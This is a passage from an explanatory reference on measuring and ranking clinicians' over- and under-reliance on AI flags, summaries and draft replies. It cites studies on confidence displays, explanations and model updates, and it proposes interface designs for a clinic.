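Review time is more useful for ruling out a check than for confirming one. If comparing a dose takes about a minute and the doctor sends the draft after four seconds, she didn't make the comparison. If she takes three minutes, she may have checked the dose, answered the phone or worked out the whole reply again. A record of whether she opened the medicine list would help, though it can't show that she looked at the right line.

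Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring how much of a task people choose to delegate. In their planned study, people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can adjust the robot's share of the work at any time. The robot manages 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, and the researchers will compare these levels with how much work people give it. They have not yet reported results. The approach would suit the clinic if doctors could choose which kinds of message the software answered automatically, but it is little help in measuring reliance on a draft that appears under every message.

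A questionnaire would be cheaper than any of these measures but much less informative for the clinic. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour between people.

Ratings can also diverge from behaviour over time. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured their response, and it found that reliance fell less than reported trust. A doctor who complains about the drafts after a bad week may therefore still send as many as before. Six studies are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason to repeat the behavioural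 measures after an update or a serious error.

### What reliance measures leave out

Even accurate measures of reliance may miss much of what makes an AI component useful. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, make this argument about AI that supports clinical decisions, drawing on their own research and other studies. They give four reasons:

- Clinicians often use part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, without accepting or rejecting the whole.
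- The AI may have a different role in a test than at work. Advice that clinicians consider carefully in a study is useless if it appears after they have already placed an order.
- The AI's task may be only part of what the clinician wants to achieve. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient.
- Clinicians find uses that nobody planned, such as using an AI explanation to discuss a decision with a patient or justify it to colleagues.

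Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but with more realistic tests that also cover clinicians' wider goals. Radiologists, for example, could write their diagnosis as free text, as they do for real patients, instead of accepting or rejecting one from the AI.

This is a strong objection to judging a whole product by its reliance scores. The doctor might reject most drafts but find that they remind her of questions to ask, and both ratios would miss that benefit. But the objection comes from a position paper, which doesn't measure how often such benefits occur or how large they are. Unplanned effects can also be harmful, since a wrong diagnosis that prompts a test may cause needless worry and expense. The objection is weaker for checking whether the doctor catches wrong doses, because a dose has a right answer and sending the wrong one is an error even if the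 rest of the draft was helpful.

The research behind these measures also differs from clinical work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance as a separate quantity, but only eight measured under-reliance. Most of the measures come from tasks with a single right answer, but the tasks generative AI writes text for often don't have one. Two experienced doctors could write different replies to the same patient, and both could be good.

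The clinic can partly solve this by dividing each draft into statements that experts can judge, such as the dose, the date of the next blood test and the advice on when to call an ambulance, and recording whether the doctor kept, corrected or removed each one. To include omissions, the experts have to list what a safe reply must contain before they see the draft. Tone and clarity can't be judged statement by statement, and the clinic would learn more about them by asking patients what they understood.

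## Building the map and ranking the decisions

By now the clinic has more findings about the doctor's use of AI than it can act on at once. A reliance map collects them in one table, with a row for each contact point, so the clinic can decide what to fix first. The map below uses new invented figures for an updated version of the doctor's software, which writes more accurate drafts and summaries than the one in earlier examples. The clinic scores how bad each mistake is in points, with 1 point for redoing a good draft.

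| Contact point | AI right | Misplaced reliance | Likely cause | Cost of an error | Chance of recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 A flag appears | 90% | Under-reliance | Past false alarms | 3 for ignoring a right flag | Fair, if she reaches the message the same day | Moderate: experts reviewed 100 flags |
| 1.2 No flag appears | Not measured | Probably over-reliance | Skimming 30 messages takes ten minutes | Not scored | Poor, unless the patient telephones | Weak: her own account |
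| 3.1 She reads the summary | 97% | Both | The full record takes five minutes to read | 10 for accepting a wrong summary | Fair, if a later check uses the full record | Weak: experts found only ten wrong summaries |
| 4.2 She adopts the draft's advice | Not measured | Probably over-reliance | She sees the draft before forming her own view | Not scored | Poor | Weak: studies of other doctors |
| 5.1 to 5.4 She sends the draft | 95% | Mostly over-reliance | Checks rarely find a fault | 20 for sending a wrong draft | Poor: a pharmacist sees at most one wrong dose in four | Moderate: experts reviewed 400 drafts, 20 of them wrong |

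The clinic hasn't studied two of these contact points properly, and it should leave those gaps visible instead of filling them with guesses.

The accuracy column depends on what counts as right. In a urology study included in Hu and colleagues' review, specialists found only 47% of replies from GPT-3.5, an older model, acceptable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. If needing any edit made a draft wrong, a draft that only needed a warmer greeting would count as wrong. In the map above, a draft is right if a doctor could safely send it without changing the medical content.

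The recovery column resembles a score from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that hospitals and manufacturers use to rank risks. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital team scored possible failures in handling tissue samples during surgery. They rated severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplied the three scores. With this method, a rare disaster (10 × 1 × 5) can score the same as a common nuisance (1 × 10 × 5). Keeping cost and recovery in separate columns avoids this problem.

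An entry in the recovery column is only useful if someone makes the later check. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* examined software that plans radiotherapy and found 79 failure modes that earlier analyses had missed. The three highest-scoring failure modes all concerned unclear roles and accountability. The clinic should therefore ask the pharmacist what she checks before counting her as a safeguard.

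*A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* names a source beside each failure mode, and the clinic can do the same in its evidence column. According to the paper's entry for an AI system's risk predictions, the only published evidence was an accuracy figure, with nothing on how many high-risk cases the system missed. Listing the evidence this way lets a reader see which rows would change most easily with better data.

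### Decisions that depend on reliance

A decision is trust-sensitive if its result changes materially with how much the person relies on the AI. Some decisions are not trust-sensitive even when people's trust is badly calibrated. Guo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which neither the person nor the AI has any useful information. Following the AI always, never or half the time gives equally poor results, so correcting the person's reliance would not help. The doctor's choice between two polite greetings isn't trust-sensitive either, because so little depends on it.

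A simple formula can rank the decisions that remain. It is this reference's own and not a validated measure:

loss = N × [(1 − a) × o × Co + a × u × Cu]

- N is the number of AI outputs.
- a is the share of outputs that are right.
- o is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts.
- u is the share of right outputs that the person rejects.
- Co is the average cost of accepting a wrong output.
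- Cu is the average cost of rejecting a right one.

The idea behind the formula is much older. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* weights the chances of misses and false alarms by their consequences to determine whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The formula applies the same reasoning to compare decisions that the person already makes using AI.

Suppose the doctor receives 1,000 messages, each with a flag, a summary and a draft.

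| Component | a | o | Co | u | Cu | Loss from over-reliance | Loss from under-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency flag | 0.90 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 50 | 1,080 | 1,130 |
| Draft reply | 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 | 95 | 595 |
| Record summary | 0.97 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 180 | 194 | 374 |

The flag comes first because 900 of the 1,000 flags are right and she ignores 360 of those. A penalty of 5 for following a wrong flag is probably too high, since she loses only a few seconds, but the flag would still come first if the penalty were zero. The summary comes last because only 30 summaries are wrong, even though she accepts 60% of those.

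The ranking depends on the harm scores. If the clinic decides that a bad reply is three times as harmful, the draft's loss rises to 1,595 and the draft moves into first place. Any score above about 41 points for a bad reply would put the draft ahead of the flag. A patient who has received a wrong dose may well choose a higher score than the clinic's manager would, so the clinic should agree on the scores before it sees the ranking.

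Measurement error matters less in this example. The clinic's estimate that she accepts half of the wrong drafts comes from only 20 drafts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.70 and a loss between 395 and 795. The flag's loss, estimated from 90 right flags, ranges from about 870 to 1,410, so the flag still ranks higher.

The choice of N can also change the order. If only one message in five had a flag, the flag's loss over 1,000 messages would be 226, the lowest of the three. The clinic should count outputs that reach a decision, which may be far fewer than the software produces. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

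In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. That makes o between 0.65 and 0.75, higher than the doctor's invented rate of 0.5.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports both kinds of error in the same people. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so u was about 0.28 and o about 0.61. In every 1,000 trials, they rejected right advice 208 times and accepted wrong advice 153 times. Under-reliance therefore did more harm overall, unless accepting wrong advice was at least 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

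### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the steps as independent, so if an error in the summary leads the doctor to send a wrong dose, the clinic could count the same harm in two rows. It is better to count the harm at the step where the error entered her work and treat the later steps as chances to catch and correct it. For the same reason, the clinic shouldn't add the three totals.

It also assumes that rejecting a correct output always causes some loss. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) disputes this for community health workers in India, arguing that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument works well for drafts. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that AI drafts could add editing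 work, so a doctor who discards a usable draft may save time. Setting Cu to zero for drafts and summaries lowers their losses to 500 and 180 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

The argument is weaker for the flag. Before the clinic bought the software, a receptionist may have phoned the doctor about worrying messages. If the receptionist stopped because the software now flags those messages, a doctor who ignores a flag no longer has the phone call as a backup.

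The loss formula leaves out the doctor's effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) includes effort in a model of when a rational person accepts advice. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −4, and working out the answer oneself takes effort worth 0.5. The person gains by following an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are (0.5 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.1). The loss formula counts the resulting errors but not the effort saved. Similarly, if the clinic made the doctor check every draft, the loss would fall, but the formula wouldn't count the extra hours of checking.

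Averages can also hide rare, severe harm. If ignoring a flag made 99 patients in 100 wait a few hours, at 1 point each, and caused the other patient harm worth 200 points, the average would be about 3 points. The clinic may still reasonably rank that decision near the top of its list, just as the US guidance on medical devices identifies critical tasks by severity.

### Ranking without measured rates

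A team designing a new product has no acceptance rates to put into a formula. Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025), in *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, offer a set of questions instead. Microsoft, which published the framework, groups them under three risk factors:

- AI mistakes: what kinds can occur, how often, and how hard they are to detect.
- Impact: what happens when users accept the mistakes, and how this differs between uses and between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks.
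- Users: which groups face more risk, for example because they are new to the task, know little about AI or trust it highly.

Teams answer these questions through testing, user feedback, impact assessments and user research. They then write down the level of risk and imagine the news headline that would follow if people relied on the product too much. The exercise can expose a serious consequence that a team has discussed only in general terms.

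The questions on detection are particularly useful because, as Microsoft notes, rare mistakes may be harder to detect and can still have a large impact. But the framework covers products that base their output on a reliable data source, and the doctor's medicine list is sometimes out of date.

A more serious limitation for mapping is that the risk questions cover only over-reliance. In the worked example, over-reliance accounts for 500 points of loss for the draft, 180 for the summary and 50 for the flag, so a team that considered only over-reliance would rank the flag last. The team can correct for this by reversing the questions to ask which correct outputs people ignore, what happens when they do, and who is most likely to ignore them. The imagined headline might then be about a patient who waited nine hours after a doctor dismissed a correct warning.

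Yocco sorts an AI system's decisions by impact and by how easily people can reverse them. He uses the result to choose what the interface should show, but it can also serve as a rough ranking.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Renaming a file | Archiving an email |
| High impact | Sending a draft to a client | Deleting a server |

At an insurer referred to as Meridian, the system logged more than 50 events for each claim. The team hid a routine server check but showed users the comparison between the repair estimate and the car's book value, because that comparison affected their payout.

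Some of his examples show how hard reversibility is to judge. People can usually retrieve an archived email, but they can't take back a message a client has read. The doctor can correct a wrong dose until the patient takes the tablet, which might be that evening. The clinic should therefore ask how long she has to correct an error and who would notice it in time.

The matrix also leaves out how often the AI is wrong and how people respond. A clinic could place both "follow or ignore a flag" and "send or correct a draft" in the high-impact, irreversible cell and still not know which to fix first. But the matrix is enough for deciding which rows to measure, and a team could complete it in an afternoon.

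### Decisions to keep with people at any accuracy

Every method so far could rank a decision lower as the AI improves. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that some decisions should stay with people however capable the AI becomes. They call these Non-Delegable Junctures, stages of a procedure where human judgement defines what it means to do the step well.

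The examples come from qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. People must choose the concepts that matter to the study, decide whether to accept, change or reject each category, and discuss the finished categories with others in the field. An AI may propose categories, but its agreement with past decisions can't show that a category is defensible. The software enforces these points by pausing until a person records a decision.

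Lehle and Kaesmayr prefer requiring people to make a decision over asking them to monitor the AI, since people monitor less closely as a system becomes more reliable. But a compulsory decision can also become a habit. A researcher could approve every category without reading it, and the record would show only that someone had approved them. Lehle and Kaesmayr present no evidence of how the design affects people's work.

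Their definition would not cover checking a dose at the clinic, because the right dose doesn't depend on who looks it up. Software could take over that check if it proved reliable enough. Setting the cut-off for urgency flags fits the definition better, because even a more accurate model can't determine how many false alarms are worth one earlier warning. Someone at the clinic has to make that choice and answer for it. The boundary is open to argument, and Lehle and Kaesmayr expect people in each field to draw their own.

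The clinic could mark such decisions in a separate column of the map. A low expected loss would then be a reason to spend less on improving the step, but not to hand it to the software.

### When the map goes out of date

Each row describes one version of a component that particular people use on a particular mix of messages. A change in the version, the people or the mix can alter the ranking, though the clinic rarely has to measure everything again.

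| Change | Rows to re-measure | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a model or its instructions | Every row that uses the changed component, and later rows that use its output | Accuracy at once; acceptance and rejection after a few weeks |
| New users | Rows with high costs, for the new users only | Acceptance and rejection |
| Different mix of messages | Rows where accuracy or cost varies by type of message | Accuracy and cost for each type, then acceptance and rejection for any type that has become common |
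| Redesigned interface | The redesigned row and the steps just before and after it | Acceptance, rejection and time taken, once early and once after habits settle |
| No known change | The two or three rows with the highest losses | A small sample every few months |

The update to the doctor's software changed the ranking. With the earlier invented figures and the same costs, the old version gives losses of 5,420 for the draft, 1,380 for the summary and 1,300 for the flag, so the draft was by far the most urgent problem. After the update, the flag comes first.

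An update can also make the AI more accurate but users' decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who learns to trust a 95% accurate system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the system now makes errors for elderly patients, where she no longer expects them.

They tested the idea in an online game in which people judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept the AI's answer or pay to work out the right one. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced errors on objects that players had learned to trust the AI to judge, the players did worse than they would have with the old AI. Updates that added no new errors improved their results. The players were online workers who could learn only the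 AI's error pattern, not the task, so experts might notice new errors sooner.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update to the doctor's software raises the number of right drafts from 70 to 95 in every 100. The five remaining wrong drafts could all be for messages that the old version handled well, which are the ones she is least likely to check. The score would then be 65 ÷ 70, or 0.93.

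Current language models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant passages were to search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human judgements more often than version 3.1 did, but with one set of instructions it got 5.7% of the judgements wrong that the older version had got right. On one set of queries, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. The clinic therefore shouldn't assume that an update that improves the drafts also improves the summaries, even if both use the same model.

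The clinic may not know when the model has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can change a hosted model while the address other software uses to reach it stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Mistral's chatbot became more cautious in its judgements from one day to the next, after a change that users saw mainly as a renamed option. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible and repeating a standard set of tests after every update. For the clinic, that set could be a few hundred old messages with agreed answers.

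The doctor is unlikely to adjust on her own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Even a small change to a component can affect how much people use it. In the New York hospital study, refining the drafting instructions raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%.

Acceptance and rejection rates need to be measured again when new people start doing a task, because people with different skills can err in opposite directions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. Some of the strongest teams relied on it too little and some of the weakest too much, while teams of middling skill struck the best balance. If a trainee takes over the doctor's inbox, the clinic can keep its accuracy figures but needs a new estimate of how many wrong drafts get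 through.

A change in the mix of messages can raise the loss even if the software and the doctor stay the same. Suppose drafts are right for 97% of messages about adults and 77% of messages about children. If 10% of messages are about children, overall accuracy is 95%. If a winter outbreak raises that share to 30%, accuracy falls to 91% and the draft's loss rises from 595 to 991. The doctor may also change her behaviour if she notices that more drafts are wrong.

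Measurements taken soon after a redesign can mislead because people are still adapting. In Bansal and colleagues' game, performance dipped after the update, then settled as players learned the new pattern. People also bring old habits to a changed product. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users found that their usual ways of writing prompts worked less well. If the clinic adds a dose check to the doctor's screen, she may catch more wrong doses but open the full record less often, so the neighbouring rows need measuring too.

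Reliance can change even when the product has not. The people in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) had no stable idea of the language models they used. One researcher thought of the model as a calculator when using it in her research, because treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. A doctor could similarly treat an AI-generated draft as a typing aid on Monday and as a second opinion on Friday, and would probably check it differently each time.

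## What the interface should show

The causes listed in the reliance map are the best guide to changing the screen, because a display that helps with one cause may do nothing for another or make it worse. The doctor ignores correct flags because of past false alarms, and she sends incorrect drafts because her checks rarely find errors, so flags and drafts need different displays.

### Confidence displays

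A confidence display shows the software's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right, as a percentage or a label such as "high". It is meant to direct the doctor's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. This works only if the estimates are accurate and vary from case to case.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. Showing "95%" on every draft would be accurate but wouldn't help the doctor choose which ones to check. If she had time to check only 200 and picked them at random, she would find about ten of the faulty ones. Now suppose the software shows 99% on 800 drafts, eight of them wrong, and 79% on the other 200, 42 of them wrong. By checking only those 200, she could find 42 faulty drafts, but she would be even less likely to catch the eight marked 99%.

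In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading confidence labels affect people. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles each. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the AI's correctness on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was misleading on seven, and was medium on the other five.

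The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label was a good guide, but by only 2 points where it was misleading. Misleading labels increased both kinds of error. The odds ratio for over-reliance was 0.46 with misleading labels and 0.14 with good ones. For under-reliance, it was 6.29 with misleading labels and 0.54 with good ones. These ratios don't directly measure how often people made each error.

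The experiment is better evidence that people follow confidence labels than that accurate labels improve decisions. Participants saw a mix of good and misleading labels, and a high or low label was right only eight times in 15. The 20-point gain therefore comes from the puzzles where following the label happened to help. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

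Participants rated advice labeled high-confidence as more useful than advice labeled low-confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). A clinic that chose a display by asking doctors which they found useful might therefore choose one that overstates the AI's confidence.

Low-confidence labels could also make the doctor's problem with flags worse. Suppose the software flags 100 messages, marking 70 "urgent" and 30 "possibly urgent", and 68 of the first group and 22 of the second are in fact urgent. She might start opening the first group promptly but dismiss the second, even though almost three-quarters of those messages are urgent. Showing how often recent flags of each kind were right would give her a better reason to open both.

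The same estimates could help with messages that have no flag. If the software sorted these by estimated urgency, she could skim the top ten in just over three minutes instead of all 30 in ten minutes. This would help only if the order was reliable, and she would probably stop reading the messages at the bottom. For drafts, a confidence display may not be possible, since language models often write text without a usable confidence score.

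### Statements of known limitations

A limitation statement describes where a component is weak, often before people start using it. It could help if the doctor overestimates what the software does, for instance by assuming it has checked the dose in a draft against the patient's medicine list.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested limitation statements with 418 adults in the UK. Each person rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. The screen showed the lesion, a score for melanoma risk, a score for the assessment's reliability, and a map of the areas that most influenced the AI. Participants first read one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment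 of the same lesion.

People who learned about this weakness differed from those who saw no examples in how much they trusted individual assessments, but the effect was inconsistent. The gap between trust and the AI's performance differed significantly between the groups on only three of six performance measures. Overall trust in the system didn't differ between the groups once the researchers controlled for factors such as a general tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference, and people's trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

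Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introduction for about 3%. But part of this difference may come from how they measured the gap. The AI did better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introduction for about 5%.

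The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether a limitation statement changes what people accept or reject. The statement was also very general. Knowing that blurred photographs can mislead the AI doesn't help anyone judge a sharp one. A specific statement at the step it concerns, such as "not compared with the medicine list" beside each dose, seems more promising because the doctor can act on it at once. But she may stop noticing it after a few hundred drafts, so the clinic should test whether it changes what she checks.

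### Explanations that make checking quicker

Researchers have tested explanations many times, mostly with disappointing results. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone deciding on a case only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is right. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most.

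Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. To confirm an AI's answer that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which can take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, though checking a proposed solution stays quick. If the route does cross a wall, it is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

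In five of 29 published results, the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations let people check the AI's answer, and they sorted the studies after the results were known. The five successes also came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where people can often recognise a right answer from the evidence. Fok and Weld count medical tasks among those where the usual explanations don't allow such a check.

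Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat over-reliance as partly a choice: people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. In experiments with mazes and a simulated AI, they varied these benefits and drawbacks and found conditions in which explanations reduced over-reliance. This is evidence that over-reliance is not simply an unavoidable feature of human thinking.

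People's need for evidence they can check may also explain why the AI's verdict on each fact didn't help them in He and colleagues' 2025 experiment. The verdicts gave them more AI judgements to check but no new evidence.

The doctor's software could list the details that influenced the draft, such as the patient's age and dizziness, but this might make the dose seem reasonable whether or not it was right. Or it could show the patient's current prescription beside the drafted dose, so that comparing them took five seconds instead of a minute. By the earlier calculation, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if at least one draft in 480 has a wrong dose. A five-second check would be worthwhile even if only one in 5,760 did, so the display would remain useful after the drafts had become much more accurate. It would still fail when the medicine list was out of date.

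### Links to sources

A link from a statement in the record summary to the original letter can also make checking quicker, but the doctor still has to open the letter and find the right sentence. Quoting the sentence beside the statement would save her that effort. In a similar case, one of the five successes in Fok and Weld's review, people answered factual questions using Wikipedia.

Links may also make a summary look reliable to people who never open them. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the mere presence of explanations increased trust in the AI's advice, in one case regardless of their quality. Links could easily have the same effect, although these studies weren't about source links. A doctor who sees a link after every sentence may assume that the software has checked that the source supports it. The clinic can log how often she opens the links, and can test whether she reads the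 sources by including a few practice summaries with links to passages that don't support the statements.

Links to sources can't show what a summary leaves out. Every sentence could have a source and the summary could still omit the patient's allergy. A list of the documents the software did not use would at least show the doctor where else to look.

### Supporting the decision from the start

All of these displays help people judge an answer the AI has already given. An interface can instead support the thinking that leads up to the decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a study of diversions, when pilots have to choose another airport because the flight can't continue as planned.

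Thirty-two professional pilots worked through three scenarios in a flight simulator, with the decision aid on a tablet beside it. In an emergency, every version of the aid showed a table of nearby airports with details such as weather, runways and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each version.

| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency | Chose the flawed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Not in use | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
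| Continuous hints | Possible problems at each airport in yellow or red | Hints adjusted to the emergency, with no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Both | The same hints | Up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |
| No AI | Not in use | The table alone | 1 of 8 |

The last column comes from a scenario in which Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which would soon fill up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The aid did not account for this traffic, and the column shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic themselves.

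Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group with no AI (*p* = 0.02), on a one-sided test uncorrected for the three comparisons. The difference between recommendations and hints, six pilots against four, could easily be due to chance. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that the hints had "led to less overreliance", a stronger claim than these numbers support.

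The pilots without AI did best in this scenario, but the researchers had designed it so that the AI's recommendation was flawed. In another scenario, an engine failed and the AI's advice was sound. Pilots with any version of the AI decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without it, although the result for recommendations alone was borderline significant.

The pilots' reasoning is more informative than these small counts. In the third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with only recommendations tended to start with the recommended airport and look for reasons against it. Those with hints had often made a plan while the flight was still normal. Pilots with both recommendations and hints often used the recommendation to confirm a plan they had already made, and they decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone (*p* = 0.07).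 In the Hamburg scenario, only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

Early support doesn't always help with the later decision. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft was in a different position. Most had prepared for an urgent landing before Hamburg closed, so their plans didn't fit the situation once it had. Hints can also bias people. The aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were safe. One said the red marking was why he had looked at Hanover.

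Thirty of the 32 pilots particularly valued having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel estimate included the final reserve, while far fewer asked how the AI worked.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool that guides pathologists to areas of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing the AI's prediction for them. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in those areas can be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear.

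Zhang and Reicherts report a similar comparison using language models. People chose investment funds with one AI that recommended funds and another that commented on their own plan and reasons. With the second, their portfolios were slightly better diversified and they made fewer trades. But they were evenly split on which AI they preferred, and found the first better for new ideas.

The doctor's software could show her the patient's relevant medicines and recent test results while she reads the message, with notes such as "dose changed in March". It could offer to write a reply once she has decided on the advice. This would address the cause at step 4.2, where she sees the draft before forming her own view. She would lose suggestions she might not have thought of, unless the software offered them after she had made a plan. Requiring her to enter her own answer first would be a stronger measure.

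### Scoring a tool on what it shows

A team might prefer to judge the whole screen against a checklist. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) presents one based on nine standards that US intelligence agencies apply to analysts' reports. Its criteria include whether the system identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty, separates evidence from assumptions and considers alternatives.

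In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust a tool more, and work better with it, when it is designed to score well on this table. One of their tools, READIT, summarises and groups documents for intelligence analysts. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built two versions of it. The high-scoring version had a chart of topic clusters, access to the original documents and a page about how the system worked. The low-scoring version had only what analysts needed to complete the task.

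In a test of an early design, 43 people recruited online watched a presentation of one of two mock-ups. Those who saw the high-scoring one reported more trust, which seemed promising, but none of the participants used the design to do any work. In the main experiment, 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used a working version to look for a terrorist plot in fictional news reports that included false leads. Each analyst wrote a 250-word report, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5.

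The team ran a parallel experiment in which 146 airport security officers used Facewise, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. The high-scoring version also showed the AI's confidence, a check of the identity document's expiry date, and a page of further details. In the table below, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between versions.

| Measure | READIT, high-scoring | READIT, low-scoring | Facewise, high-scoring | Facewise, low-scoring |
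|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 27.8* | 19.9 | 26.5* | 21.0 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | 4.62* | 4.18 |
| Credibility | 5.39* | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Perceived risk | 2.55* | 3.33 | 2.67* | 3.10 |
| Performance | Report score of 2.82 | Report score of 3.33 | 77% accuracy | 75% accuracy |

Higher trust didn't come with better performance in either experiment. Analysts found the high-scoring READIT more credible and less risky, but their reports were no better. The analysts also took about ten minutes longer on average, according to Cohen and colleagues. Officers trusted the high-scoring Facewise more and took two seconds longer over each pair of photographs, with no significant gain in accuracy. It isn't clear that Facewise deserved the extra trust, since it was right only about 56% of the time on a set of difficult photographs.

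The READIT result comes from only 23 analysts, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the added information. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on report scores runs from about two points worse to one point better. Salehi and colleagues also found that people who gave a tool higher scorecard ratings tended to trust it more, but they gave both ratings in one sitting. Because the versions differed in several ways, neither experiment isolates the effect of source access or a confidence score. The clinic could use the scorecard as a reminder of what information to consider showing, but not as evidence that a screen will improve decisions.

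### Which display for which cause

The table below matches displays to the causes in the doctor's reliance map. It also includes a cause the map left out, which is that she may overestimate what the software checks. The ratings reflect evidence that a display improves decisions, not evidence that people like or trust it.

| Cause | Display | How it could backfire | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
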